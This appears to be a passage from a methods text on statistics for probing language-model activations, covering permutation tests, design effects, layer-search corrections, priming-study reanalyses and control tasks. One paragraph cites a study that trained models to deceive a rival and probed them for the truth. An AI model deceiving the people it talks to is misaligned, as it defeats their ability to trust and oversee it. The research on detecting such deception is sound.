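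Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict from the activations whether the model's final answer will be correct. Every token in a response has the same label. If she splits the tokens at random, each response appears in both the training and the test data, so the probe can identify the response and output its label. It could be right 90 percent of the time without detecting any sign of correctness.

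If she shuffles the 50 labels among the 50 responses, the null scores will rise to about the real score and expose the problem, because recognising a response helps the probe as much with shuffled labels as with real ones. Shuffling the labels token by token would not expose it. Tokens from the same response would then have different labels, so recognising the response would not help. The null scores would fall to about 50 percent, and the real score would look far better than chance.

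In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, Mozaffari and Nadi (2026) classify people and tasks from eye movements. They shuffle labels at the level where each label originates, and only within blocks that preserve the design of the experiment. For example, when the label is whether someone is a native reader, all of that person's trials receive the same shuffled label. The same rule can be applied to probing.

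| Data | What to shuffle | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| One item per prompt | Individual labels | The number of items in each class |
| Many tokens per response, one label per response | Labels of whole responses | All tokens in a response share a label |
| Matched true and false sentences | The two labels within each pair | One true and one false sentence per pair |
| Several templates, each with both classes | Labels within each template | Each template's share of positives |

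When there are few groups, the smallest possible p-value can be high no matter how many shuffles the researcher runs. Six responses, three from each class, can be labelled in only 20 different ways, so p can't be smaller than 0.05. Ten responses, five from each class, can be labelled in 252 ways, which lowers the minimum to 0.004.

### How much correlated items are worth

To see how much correlation weakens the evidence, take m items from one group, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so it is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². For independent items it would be mσ². The ratio of the two is the *design effect*:

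design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. Fifty responses of 200 tokens each, with a correlation of 0.5 between tokens in the same response, have a design effect of 100.5, so the 10,000 tokens are as informative as about 100 independent ones. The standard error is about ten times larger than it would be if the tokens were independent, and a z of 7 calculated under that assumption falls to 0.7.

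| Correlation within a response | Design effect | Equivalent independent tokens | A naive z of 7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 7.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 3,344 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 478 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 100.5 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 0.5 |

Even a correlation of ρ = 0.01 removes two-thirds of the information. Longer responses hardly help, because at ρ = 0.5 tokens from the same 50 responses cannot provide more information than 100 independent tokens, however many there are.

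The relevant correlation is between the quantities the researcher averages, such as whether the probe was right about each token. It can be much lower than the correlation between the activations themselves. The researcher can check it quickly by computing the probe's accuracy separately for each response. If tokens were independent and accuracy were close to 50 percent, these accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. A standard deviation of 35 points would imply a correlation of about 0.5.

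*Grouped cross-validation* puts all items from a group in the same fold, so the score isn't inflated by test responses the probe saw during training. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split for 12,000 brain recordings of one person imagining the digits 0 to 9. It assigns whole recording runs to training, validation or testing, because slow physiological changes make neighbouring trials alike. A classifier identified 22.6 percent of the digits in new recordings, compared with 10 percent for guessing (p < 0.00001).

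Leakage usually inflates a score, but it can also lower one. Yen's training data consisted of pairs of nearly identical items with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe gave the test item the training item's label, which was wrong. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24 percent. Keeping both members of each pair in the same set raised it to 56 percent.

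Tokens within a test response are still dependent when folds are grouped, so the standard error has to be corrected separately. If each response has one label, the simplest method is to average the probe's scores within each response and run an ordinary t-test on the 50 averages. If responses contain both classes, the researcher can compute the difference in average score between the classes within each response and test whether the mean difference is zero.

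A *clustered standard error* keeps all the items but adds up the errors within a group before squaring them. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a is the overall accuracy and n is the number of items, then

SE² = Σ over groups (Σ within group (c − a))² / n².

Mistakes that a group shares therefore count in full instead of averaging out. A *cluster bootstrap* has much the same effect. It repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recomputes the score. With only a dozen or so groups, both methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow, so shuffling whole groups is safer.

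Sometimes the correction makes no practical difference. In one of Yen's comparisons, the 67 positive claims came from biographies of 63 people. The 95 percent interval for the AUC was 0.866 to 0.939 with the cluster bootstrap and 0.863 to 0.940 when each claim counted as independent.

### Seeds, splits and folds

Researchers often train a probe with several random seeds, or on several random splits, and test whether the average score exceeds chance. Suppose chance is 50 percent and a probe averages 52 percent over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Treating the seeds as five independent experiments gives a standard error of 0.09 points and a t of 22. But if every run used the same 400 test sentences, the accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the probe is less than one standard error above chance. A logistic regression with a unique solution gives the same weights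 with every seed, so the standard deviation could be zero and the t infinite.

Repeating a measurement on the same data can show that it is stable, but not that it would hold on new data. Yen regenerated every set of claims five times, and the AUC at any given layer barely changed, although the average AUC ranged from 0.19 at one layer to 0.97 at another. Yen points out that this stability is not evidence of a signal, because any fixed direction has a fixed AUC at each layer.

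Seeds that change the network itself are more informative. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained three copies of a model to deceive a rival and probed each for the truth. One probe, trained only on conversations where the model had reason to be honest, had an AUC of 0.006 ± 0.005 on conversations with the rival, which means it ranked the answers almost perfectly in reverse. The three runs show how much results vary with training, but Jayabahu notes that their standard deviation is not a confidence interval. With three runs, a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean would extend about 2.5 standard deviations either side of it. That interval would still not cover variation between prompt templates, because a random split puts similar prompts in both the training and test sets.

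Cross-validation folds test different items, but their results are correlated because the folds share data. In five-fold cross-validation, any two probes share three-quarters of their training data, and each item is training data for four probes and test data for the fifth. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that this correlation makes the usual standard error too small. In difficult cases, confidence intervals miss the true error two to three times as often as they should.

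In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), nominal 95 percent intervals from cross-validation on 1,833 real datasets contained the true value only 55 percent of the time on average. That average includes decision trees, which are very sensitive to small changes in the training data, so coverage may be higher for linear probes. Deliberately widening the intervals, by not dividing the standard deviation between folds by the square root of the number of folds, raised coverage to about 87 percent.

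No simple correction can solve this in general. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of k-fold cross-validation for all data, as *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019) explains. However, *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) derives intervals that become exact as the dataset grows, provided the fitted model changes little when one training item changes. These intervals cover only the average error of the k models that the researcher trained. A well-regularised probe with plenty of data probably satisfies the stability condition, but one with 4,096 weights and a few hundred sentences may not.

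Bates and colleagues propose *nested cross-validation*, which repeats cross-validation inside the training data to estimate the missing variance. Mozaffari and Nadi instead resample whole participants and refit the classifier each time. In their simulations, the method's nominal 95 percent intervals covered the true value 99.7 percent of the time. Because the intervals are so conservative, the method detected one weak effect in only 8 percent of simulated datasets with 65 participants.

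A permutation test avoids the problem of correlated folds because it treats the whole cross-validated score as a single number. The folds are just as correlated in the shuffled runs, so the null distribution already reflects the correlation. For a confidence interval, the simplest solution is to evaluate a frozen probe on one large test set, used only once.

### When the null is not centred at chance

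Vicidomini ran 200 shuffles on the well-known facts. Each shuffle swapped the true and false labels within randomly chosen pairs and kept the highest AUC across all 29 layers, as in the real analysis. These AUCs averaged 0.588, and 5 percent of them exceeded 0.664. The best of 29 chance results is usually above 0.5, especially with only 45 pairs. The real AUC of 0.938 is far above the shuffled results, but an AUC of 0.62 would have been within the range expected by chance.

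The null can be far higher if the labels are related to something else in the data. In one of Mozaffari and Nadi's datasets, programmers read two short programs and answered a question about each. A classifier told correct answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.72, using only how the reader's gaze was spread over the screen. Most of the wrong answers concerned one program, whose code had a different shape on the screen. When Mozaffari and Nadi shuffled the answers within each program, preserving that imbalance, the AUC still averaged 0.71, because the classifier had learned which program people were reading.

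A null can also lie below chance. Suppose we have 50 true and 50 false sentences and hold out one true sentence. The training set now has 49 true sentences and 50 false ones. A probe that finds no signal and guesses the more common class will wrongly answer "false". The same happens whichever sentence we hold out, so its accuracy is zero.

Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, found a milder bias when identifying imagined words from electrical recordings of the brain. After they shuffled labels within each person and retrained the decoders, accuracy averaged 49.1 percent over 40 two-class tests within individuals. When they trained on some people and tested on others, the null accuracy was almost exactly at chance. They conclude that a decoder trained on shuffled labels learns the reverse of the pattern in the test fold, which makes p-values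 too small.

Rosenblatt and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a biased score doesn't invalidate a permutation test if the bias is the same in every shuffle. Whether that applies here depends on the hypothesis. If the real labels are also in random order, the real score has the same bias and the p-value is valid. But if the claim is that accuracy exceeds 50 percent, a score of exactly 50 percent shouldn't count as support, even if it is higher than most scores in a null distribution centred at 49.1 percent. If the trials have a structured order, the real score could also escape the bias that affects the shuffles. Adeika and Osuagwu therefore compare accuracy with exact chance thresholds and use shuffling only to check that their pipeline doesn't create a signal. Their main positive result, 31.5 percent accuracy for five phrases, holds either way because it exceeds both the null of 19.7 percent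 and the nominal chance level of 20 percent.

The method of combining folds can also shift the null. A pooled AUC ranks the outputs of all folds together, but these come from different probes and may not be on the same scale. In Mozaffari and Nadi's simulations with no signal, the pooled AUC averaged 0.43 to 0.44 when each participant had a single label, and 0.39 when the classes were also unequal. Computing the AUC within each fold and giving every fold a similar mix of classes brought the average back to about 0.50.

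### Searching over layers

Suppose a researcher uses 400 sentences to test probes at 40 layers, none of which carries the information. Each accuracy varies around 50 percent with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the layers are independent, the highest of the 40 accuracies is on average 55.4 percent, or 2.16 standard errors above the mean. A test that ignored the other 39 layers would give that accuracy a p-value of about 0.015.

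Shuffled labels produce the same pattern in practice. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether language models would answer medical questions correctly. With shuffled labels, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best-layer AUCs averaged 0.54 to 0.58 across four styles of question, and one reached 0.622. Real labels gave clearly higher AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77. An AUC of 0.60, however, would have been well above the all-layer average for shuffled labels but within the range of their best-layer results.

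A *maximum-statistic test* accounts for the search across layers. In each shuffle, the researcher gives every layer the same shuffled labels and records only the highest score. Comparing the best layer's real score with these maxima gives its p-value. In the 40-layer example, a layer tested alone needs a score of 54.1 percent to be significant at the 0.05 level, while the best of 40 independent layers needs 57.5 percent. Real layers are correlated, so the correct threshold is between these two values. The test produces this threshold automatically because shuffling the labels preserves the correlations between layers. If some layers have much noisier scores than others, the researcher should standardise each layer's score first, or the noisy layers will supply most of the maxima.

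Holm's method needs only a list of p-values. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. In Yen's comparison with random directions, layer 18 had an uncorrected p-value of 0.046, which became 0.93 after correction for 21 layers. Yen also trained 100 probes on shuffled labels, but the smallest p-value possible with 100 shuffles is about 0.01, so no result could have survived the correction. A permutation test needs at least 420 shuffles to produce a p-value below 0.05/21.

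Both methods limit the probability of any false positive. This suits a claim that some layer carries the property, but it can be too strict for mapping which layers do. *False-discovery control* instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. With 40 layers, a single significant layer needs p ≤ 0.00125, but ten layers can pass together if they all have p ≤ 0.0125. Adeika and Osuagwu used this method for families of related tests. In 482 pairings, they also trained decoders on one person and tested them on another. About 24 pairings would have been significant at 0.05 by chance, and none were significant after correction.

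The count of tests should include everything the researcher tried, even if the paper reports only one result. Trying every combination of 32 layers, five token positions and three types of probe makes 480 tests.

None of these corrections changes the score itself. Suppose all 40 layers have a true accuracy of 60 percent. On 400 test sentences, the best of them would average 65.3 percent if the layers were independent. A maximum-statistic test would correctly find it significant, but 65 percent would overstate the effect size, since the layer would average 60 percent on new data. The inflation is smaller if the layers are strongly correlated or if one layer is far better than the rest.

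A separate selection set keeps the search for the best probe from biasing the p-value and the effect size. The researcher chooses the layer, position and probe on validation data, then scores only that combination on test data she did not use to choose it. The test score is an unbiased estimate, and the p-value needs no correction because there is only one test. However, this leaves fewer items for training and testing. When data are scarce, she can choose the layer separately for each training fold by cross-validating within it.

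### Testing accuracy or the difference in means

In the earlier example with d = 0.1 and n = 10,000 items per class, testing accuracy instead of the difference in means lowered the statistic from 7.1 to 5.6. A short calculation shows where the loss comes from. Near zero, the normal curve has a height of 1/√(2π), so the accuracy Φ(d/2) is about 0.5 + d/(2√(2π)). With 2n items, its standard error is 0.5/√(2n). Dividing the margin over chance by the standard error gives

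z = d · √(n/π),

compared with d · √(n/2) for the difference in means. The accuracy statistic is therefore √(2/π), or about 80 percent, of the other one. The AUC avoids most of this loss because it uses the order of the scores instead of only which side of a threshold they fall on. In the same example, it is 6.9 standard errors above 0.5.

Small test sets also reduce statistical power, because accuracy can take only a few values. With ten items and two equally likely answers, eight correct gives a p-value of 0.055 and nine gives 0.011. A test at the 0.05 level therefore requires nine correct, which makes its actual false-positive rate only 1.1 percent. In simulations with 40 items and 23 dimensions, Rosenblatt and colleagues found that tests for a difference in means detected moderate effects more often than tests of accuracy did, while both kept false positives below 5 percent.

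Training the classifier reduces power further, but the size of the loss is less clear than the earlier 6.3-fold figure suggests. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) derived the formulas behind that figure for the test that trains on half of the data. They found that the test's power improves with more data at the same rate as the best possible test's, apart from a constant factor. By their formulas, when there are many dimensions and the signal is weak, the accuracy statistic is smaller than the best possible one by a factor of √(2π), or about 2.5.

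Rosenblatt and colleagues square this factor to get 6.3. Squaring would be correct if the statistics grew with the square root of the number of items, but here they grow in proportion to the number of items, so the formulas imply that 2.5 times as many would be enough. The derivation also uses the variance for the test items of one class, although the score averages over both classes. Correcting this lowers the factor to √π, or about 1.8.

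Direct tests also have limits. Hotelling's T², the classical multivariate version, requires more items than activations because it inverts the estimated correlation matrix of the activations. With 1,116 training sentences and 4,096 activations, that matrix can't be inverted without regularisation. A test for a difference in means also misses classes that differ only in spread.

A practical compromise is to train the probe on one part of the data and run a t-test on its raw scores for the rest. This avoids thresholding and works with any number of activations. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) develops a related test that uses a classifier's predicted probabilities. It approximates the likelihood-ratio test, so with enough data it should keep all the information that an accuracy test discards. An accuracy test still makes sense when the claim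 is about how often a particular classifier will be right. For such claims, Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend the leave-one-out bootstrap over k-fold cross-validation. The bootstrap draws many resampled training sets and scores each item only with classifiers that weren't trained on it.

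## Reanalysed human experiments: significant differences with near-chance classification

In 2014, ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney reported that people detect lies more accurately unconsciously than consciously. Newspapers presented the finding as advice to trust your instincts. Franz and von Luxburg reanalysed the data and found that the unconscious responses were almost useless for telling liars from truth-tellers, even though the reported effect was statistically significant.

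### Unconscious lie detection

Participants first watched videos of two suspects under interrogation, one lying and one telling the truth, without knowing which was which. In the direct task, they looked at pictures of the suspects and judged who had lied. They were right 49.6 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The indirect task measured reaction times. A suspect's picture appeared very briefly and was masked to keep participants from consciously seeing it. They then categorised a clearly visible word, such as "honest" or "deceitful", as relating to truth or lies. A trial was congruent if the picture matched the word, such as a liar's face before "deceitful". On average, the 66 participants responded 4.4 milliseconds faster on congruent trials (t(65) = 2.22, p = 0.03). The original researchers took this as evidence of "accurate unconscious assessments" that conscious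 thought could make inaccurate.

The difference in speed suggests that the hidden pictures affected the responses. But the study reported an accuracy for the direct task and only a significant difference for the indirect one. Because the data were public, Franz and von Luxburg could calculate the indirect task's accuracy by using each reaction time to guess whether its trial was congruent.

The simplest classifier labelled a trial as congruent if it was faster than the participant's median, and incongruent otherwise. It was right 50.6 percent of the time. Another classifier learned a threshold from half of each participant's trials and was right on 49.3 percent of the other half.

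The first figure is easy to check by hand. The standard deviation of a participant's reaction times across trials averaged 146.5 ms. The class separation is therefore d = 4.4/146.5 = 0.03, and the best accuracy is Φ(d/2) = Φ(0.015) = 50.6 percent.

Franz and von Luxburg tried every possible threshold on all of each participant's trials and kept the most accurate one. The average accuracy was 53.7 percent, the highest that any single threshold per participant could achieve on these data. This figure is inflated because the search also fits chance variation in the sample. With about 180 trials of each kind per participant, the best threshold would average about 53 percent accuracy even if the data were pure noise. The original study had described an accuracy of 54 percent as "detection incompetence".

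Meyen and colleagues estimate a standard error of 0.3 percentage points for the 50.6 percent accuracy and 1.4 points for the direct task's 49.6 percent. The two accuracies don't differ significantly, so the data provide no evidence that unconscious lie detection is better.

### Choosing the denominator

The original study reported an effect size of d = 0.27. Franz and von Luxburg's value of 0.03 comes from the same data. Both are correct, but they differ because each is the same 4.4 ms difference divided by a different spread.

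| Spread | Size | 4.4 ms divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Single trials within a participant | 146.5 ms | d = 0.03 |
| Average differences across participants | about 16 ms | d = 0.27 |
| Standard error of the overall average | 2.0 ms | t = 2.2 |

Each participant's average difference comes from about 180 trials of each kind, which reduces the trial-to-trial noise in that difference to about 146.5 × √(2/180) = 15.4 ms. Most of the 16 ms spread across participants is therefore leftover trial noise. Averaging over 66 participants reduces the standard error of the overall mean difference to about 2 ms.

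The d of 0.27 therefore depends on the length of the experiment. With four times as many trials per participant, the leftover noise would halve and d would rise to about 0.5, although a single reaction time would be no more informative than before. Because this d grows with the number of trials, though not systematically with the number of participants, we can't use it to judge how well anyone could classify a single trial.

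The same applies when a researcher averages a probe's scores over all the tokens in each response. A d based on the spread of those averages suits a monitor that scores finished responses, but it could greatly overstate how well the probe classifies single tokens.

### Priming experiments

The lie-detection study followed a common method in research on unconscious priming, where a hidden stimulus (the prime) affects responses to a visible one (the target). Researchers first show that participants can barely classify the prime when asked about it. They then find that the prime has a significant effect on reaction times or brain activity, and conclude that participants process it better than they can report.

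Meyen and colleagues reanalysed 15 influential studies that used this reasoning. They chose eight for their relevance and found the other seven by searching for papers on unconscious priming with more than 150 citations. Data from single trials are often unavailable for older studies, so they worked backwards from the published t values. Rearranging the earlier formula for N people who each complete K trials gives

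d ≈ t · √((q² + 4/K) / N),

where q again measures how much the true effect varies between people. (Their version also includes a correction for small N.) The papers supply t, K and N but usually not q. Meyen and colleagues assumed q = 0.15, the largest value they considered plausible. A larger q gives a larger d for the indirect task, so this choice favours the original claims.

One of the most cited studies, by Dehaene and colleagues (1998), used numbers as primes. Participants decided whether a visible number was larger or smaller than 5, and were 24 ms faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5. The study had 12 participants with 512 trials each, and t was about 6.1. From these values, Meyen and colleagues estimate a d of 0.29, or about 56 percent accuracy. When other participants tried to tell hidden numbers from random letters, their d was 0.2, or 54 percent accuracy. The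 difference of 0.09 has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.35.

The 15 studies contain 44 such comparisons, and the original researchers claimed better indirect performance in all of them. Meyen and colleagues found a significant indirect advantage in eight, a significant direct advantage in one, and no significant difference in the other 35. No study had a significant indirect advantage in every comparison.

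Eight significant advantages are still more than the one or so that chance alone would produce in 44 independent comparisons. The generous value of q and flaws in the experiments may each explain some of the excess. One of the studies with a significant advantage excluded participants who did well on the direct task. Some of them had probably been lucky, so excluding them biases the direct score downwards. Another study asked about the prime only after participants had responded to the target, when their memory of the prime may have faded.

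The 35 non-significant differences don't show that direct and indirect performance are equal either. Meyen and colleagues calculate that the 1998 study had only a 46 percent chance of detecting an indirect advantage of 0.25 in d. They conclude only that the usual reasoning fails to establish an indirect advantage, and they cite Schmidt's (2002) experiment with coloured primes as a case where one does appear.

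They also repeated the reaction-time part of the 1998 study with 24 participants and 256 trials per task. Participants classified 54.9 percent of the primes correctly, the same accuracy as splitting reaction times at the median. This time the participants' own classification was significantly better than chance (p < 0.001). Keeping only the first seven participants and their first 112 trials, as in the original sample, raised d slightly from 0.26 to 0.31, but the result was no longer significant (p = 0.085). The original study may therefore have found no significant ability to classify the primes only because it had so few participants.

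### Direct tests with more and less visible primes

*Number processing outside awareness?* (Zerweck, Kao and colleagues, 2021) reports three more experiments with hidden numbers. In the first, 18 participants classified 54.1 percent of primes correctly, while classification based on their reaction times was correct on 55.3 percent of trials. The difference in d was 0.04 (p = 0.5). The experiment had a 91 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25, so it is much stronger evidence than the original study against a sizeable advantage for reaction times.

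Another experiment varied how long the prime was visible. At 40 ms, direct performance was not significantly above chance (p = 0.12), but the priming effect was significant (p = 0.006). The two tasks had the same d of 0.17, though researchers would usually interpret this pattern of significance as unconscious processing. This group had only 15 participants, so the comparison couldn't rule out a modest difference between the tasks.

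The remaining experiment varied the prime's brightness and had 20 participants. The table gives the accuracy on each task at six of the eight brightness levels.

| Prime brightness (cd/m²) | Direct answers | Reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49.8% | 49.0% |
| 1.4 | 52.0% | 51.5% |
| 2.9 | 60.9% | 51.3% |
| 4.9 | 69.8% | 53.5% |
| 7.8 | 75.6% | 55.0% |
| 16.4 | 84.5% | 59.0% |

At 4.9 cd/m², where the reaction-time accuracy first became significant, direct answers were already far more accurate. In the last row, participants could identify most of the brightest primes, so their brains clearly had the information, yet their reaction times revealed little of it. Participants were trying to identify the prime in only one of the tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Low accuracy from reaction times therefore doesn't prove that the brain processed the prime poorly.

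The reanalyses face two main objections. The first is that if participants can't classify the prime at all, any priming effect implies better indirect than direct performance. Meyen and colleagues accept this, but reply that researchers can only estimate direct performance, and a non-significant result doesn't establish that it is zero. The second is that splitting reaction times at the median discards information. Zerweck and colleagues reply that direct answers are also limited to two options, so the split treats both tasks alike. At a reviewer's suggestion, they also tried a median that adapted as participants sped up with practice, which lowered d from 0.26 to 0.24.

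*Neural mechanisms of response priming do not support veridical unconscious processing* reports two experiments with electrical brain recordings (EEG), which might be more sensitive than reaction times. Direct measures were again more sensitive than indirect ones. *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* presents new data on priming by word meaning and finds that whether the effects count as unconscious depends critically on the choice of analysis.

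### Decoding brain activity

Neuroscientists also train classifiers on brain recordings, which they call decoding. In *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, Hebart and Baker (2017) distinguish between decoding for prediction and decoding for interpretation. The methods were developed for practical applications that needed accurate predictions, and neuroscientists later adopted them to study how the brain works. A brain–computer interface with 55 percent accuracy is of little use, even if that accuracy is statistically significant. But the same accuracy may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether a brain region carries any information about faces. *Decoding the Brain* argues that even then, significant decoding shows only that the information is latent in the activity, not that the region represents it.

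Decoding studies often have few trials, and small samples can produce high accuracies by chance. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 datasets of noise, gave the samples arbitrary labels and applied three common types of classifier with cross-validation. With fewer than 100 samples, some two-class accuracies reached 70 percent. Changing the number of folds or repeating the cross-validation barely reduced the variation. The same problem appeared in real recordings made before a stimulus, which should contain no information about the stimulus.

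For two classes, accuracy must exceed 70 percent with 20 samples, 58 percent with 100, or 53.6 percent with 500 to be significant at the 0.05 level. The expected accuracy from guessing is 50 percent at any sample size, and small samples only widen the spread around it, though Combrisson and Jerbi describe the 50 percent chance level as valid only for infinite samples. In *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) question using accuracy to illustrate effect size when samples and effects are both small.

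### What a group average establishes

Many decoding studies train a separate classifier for each person, then use a t-test to check whether the average accuracy exceeds chance. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argue that a significant result shows only that some people have the effect, not that the effect is typical.

Their argument depends on the difference between estimated and true accuracy. An estimate can fall below 50 percent by chance. But if a classifier learns from a person's own data, its true accuracy shouldn't be below 50 percent, because it can learn whichever pattern that person has. The population's average true accuracy can then equal 50 percent only if everyone's does. Rejecting the null hypothesis that the average is 50 percent therefore means only that at least some people are above 50 percent. A difference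 in average brain activity doesn't have this problem, because it can be positive in some people and negative in others.

Suppose one person in five has a true accuracy of 75 percent and everyone else is at 50 percent, so the average is 55 percent. With 50 people and 100 test trials each, the t-test would typically give a t of about 3.2, even though four-fifths of the population have no decodable information. If everyone's true accuracy were 55 percent, the average would be the same, but t would be about 7. A plot of the individual accuracies would help distinguish these cases. Allefeld and colleagues recommend estimating what proportion of the population has the effect instead of testing the average.

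Similarly, if a researcher trains separate probes on 20 models and averages their accuracies, a significant average doesn't show that the property is decodable in most of the models. This reasoning assumes that each probe is trained and tested on the same kind of data. Allefeld and colleagues note that true accuracy can fall below chance when a classifier is tested under different conditions from those it was trained on. This happened when the truth probes of Poulis and colleagues ranked negated sentences in reverse.

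### Measurement noise

Brain researchers can defend low accuracies on the grounds that their instruments blur the signal. An fMRI scanner, for example, measures changes in blood oxygenation, not the firing of individual neurons. Suppose the neural responses to two kinds of picture have a separation of d, and the scanner adds independent noise whose standard deviation is r times that of the responses within each class. The separation in the recordings is then

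recorded d = d / √(1 + r²).

If d = 2, a classifier with direct access to the responses would be right 84 percent of the time. With r = 10, the recorded separation is only 0.2 and accuracy falls to 54 percent, so low accuracy can come from a strong neural signal.

But a weak neural signal recorded without noise would give the same 54 percent, so supporting the defence requires evidence about the noise. One way to get it is to show each picture repeatedly and average the recordings. If the noise is independent each time, 100 repetitions reduce r from 10 to 1, which would raise accuracy to 76 percent in this example. Averaging wouldn't help if the low accuracy came from stable differences between pictures of the same kind.

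This defence doesn't apply to probes. Running the same sentence through the same network twice gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, so there is no measurement noise to average away. Activations do vary between sentences with the same label, but that variation is part of the network's response, and a monitor would have to work despite it.

A low probe score can understate how much information the activations contain. The probe may have had too little training data, or the information may be at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't decode. Labelling mistakes also lower the score. If 10 percent of the test labels are wrong at random, a probe that is correct 75 percent of the time will score 70 percent. Researchers can test these explanations by adding training data, trying other probes or checking the labels.

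The main lesson of the priming studies also applies to claims that a model's activations contain more information than its answers show. Suppose a model answers 53 percent of 500 yes-or-no questions correctly, while a probe gets 54 percent of 20,000 right. Only the probe's accuracy is significantly above chance, but the two accuracies differ by only one percentage point. To show that the probe does better, the researcher should score both on the same questions and report a confidence interval for the difference.

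## Controlled experiments: comparing a probe with untrained networks and control tasks

A probe that answers 54 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly beats guessing by four points but beats a model with 53 percent accuracy by only one. Whether there is an effect, and how large it is, therefore depends on the baseline.

In a hypothetical example, a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a middle layer with 97 percent accuracy. Always answering with the most common tag gets 14 percent, a probe on the input embeddings gets 90 percent, and a probe on the same network before training gets 94 percent. The probe's improvement is 83, 7 or 3 percentage points, depending on the baseline. With 50,000 independent test words, even the smallest improvement would be about 23 standard errors from zero, so all three are highly significant, but they support different claims.

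### What each baseline tests

| Baseline | How to get its score | What it means if the probe scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Always give the most common label | Something in the activations helps to predict the label, unless test data leaked into training |
| Shuffled labels | Rerun the whole analysis with the labels reassigned at random | The labels are related to the activations, and the score isn't just a product of the procedure |
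| Input embeddings | Train the probe on the vectors that enter the first layer | The property is easier to read off at this layer than at the input |
| Untrained network | Train the probe on the same architecture with random weights | Training made the property easier to read off |
| Control task | Train the probe to predict an arbitrary label for each word | The probe isn't simply memorising a label for each word |

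Comparing a probe with guessing and with a probe trained on shuffled labels helps show whether the information is present. These comparisons can't separate the network's contribution from what was already in the input, because a probe will beat both baselines when the property is obvious from the input.

The input embeddings are a stricter baseline, but they are also learned. A language model gives "Paris" the same input vector in every sentence, and training may have shaped that vector to reflect facts about Paris. A probe that does no better on layer 10 than on the embeddings could still be using information the model learned.

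An untrained network can be a surprisingly strong baseline. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so different words still produce different activations. With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn which of these arbitrary vectors belong to nouns. The probe then succeeds because of the labels and the input information preserved in the activations.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, suggest several other baselines, including a partially trained checkpoint, a network with only some blocks reinitialised, and a random rotation of the activations. They point out that each tests something different. A rotation, for example, is useless for testing the accuracy of a standard linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and get the same score (provided the researcher doesn't rescale each neuron's activations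 separately). The rotation is better suited to testing claims about single neurons, because it mixes them together.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to know how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers.

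Their control task gives every distinct word a random tag, drawn in proportion to how often the real tags occur. If "dog" gets tag 17, then every "dog" in the training and test data has tag 17. The random tags have no grammatical pattern, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

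The table compares a linear probe with a small neural network (an MLP with one hidden layer). The untrained network is a recurrent layer with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Untrained network | MLP | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
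| ELMo layer 1 | MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| ELMo layer 2 | MLP | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

On layer 1, the two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the MLP also predicts 92.8 percent of the random tags correctly, so its accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, a common way to restrain a flexible probe, did little to make MLPs more selective, though other restrictions worked.

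The linear probe has a selectivity of 20.6 points even on the untrained network, whose recurrent layer has learned nothing, so a selectivity of 26 points should not be read as 26 points of grammatical information. Layer 1 of ELMo exceeds the untrained network by 5.4 points in selectivity but only 0.9 points in accuracy. Layer 2 is the most selective but slightly less accurate than layer 1. Its higher selectivity comes entirely from a lower score on random tags, which means that individual words are harder for the probe to recognise in that layer.

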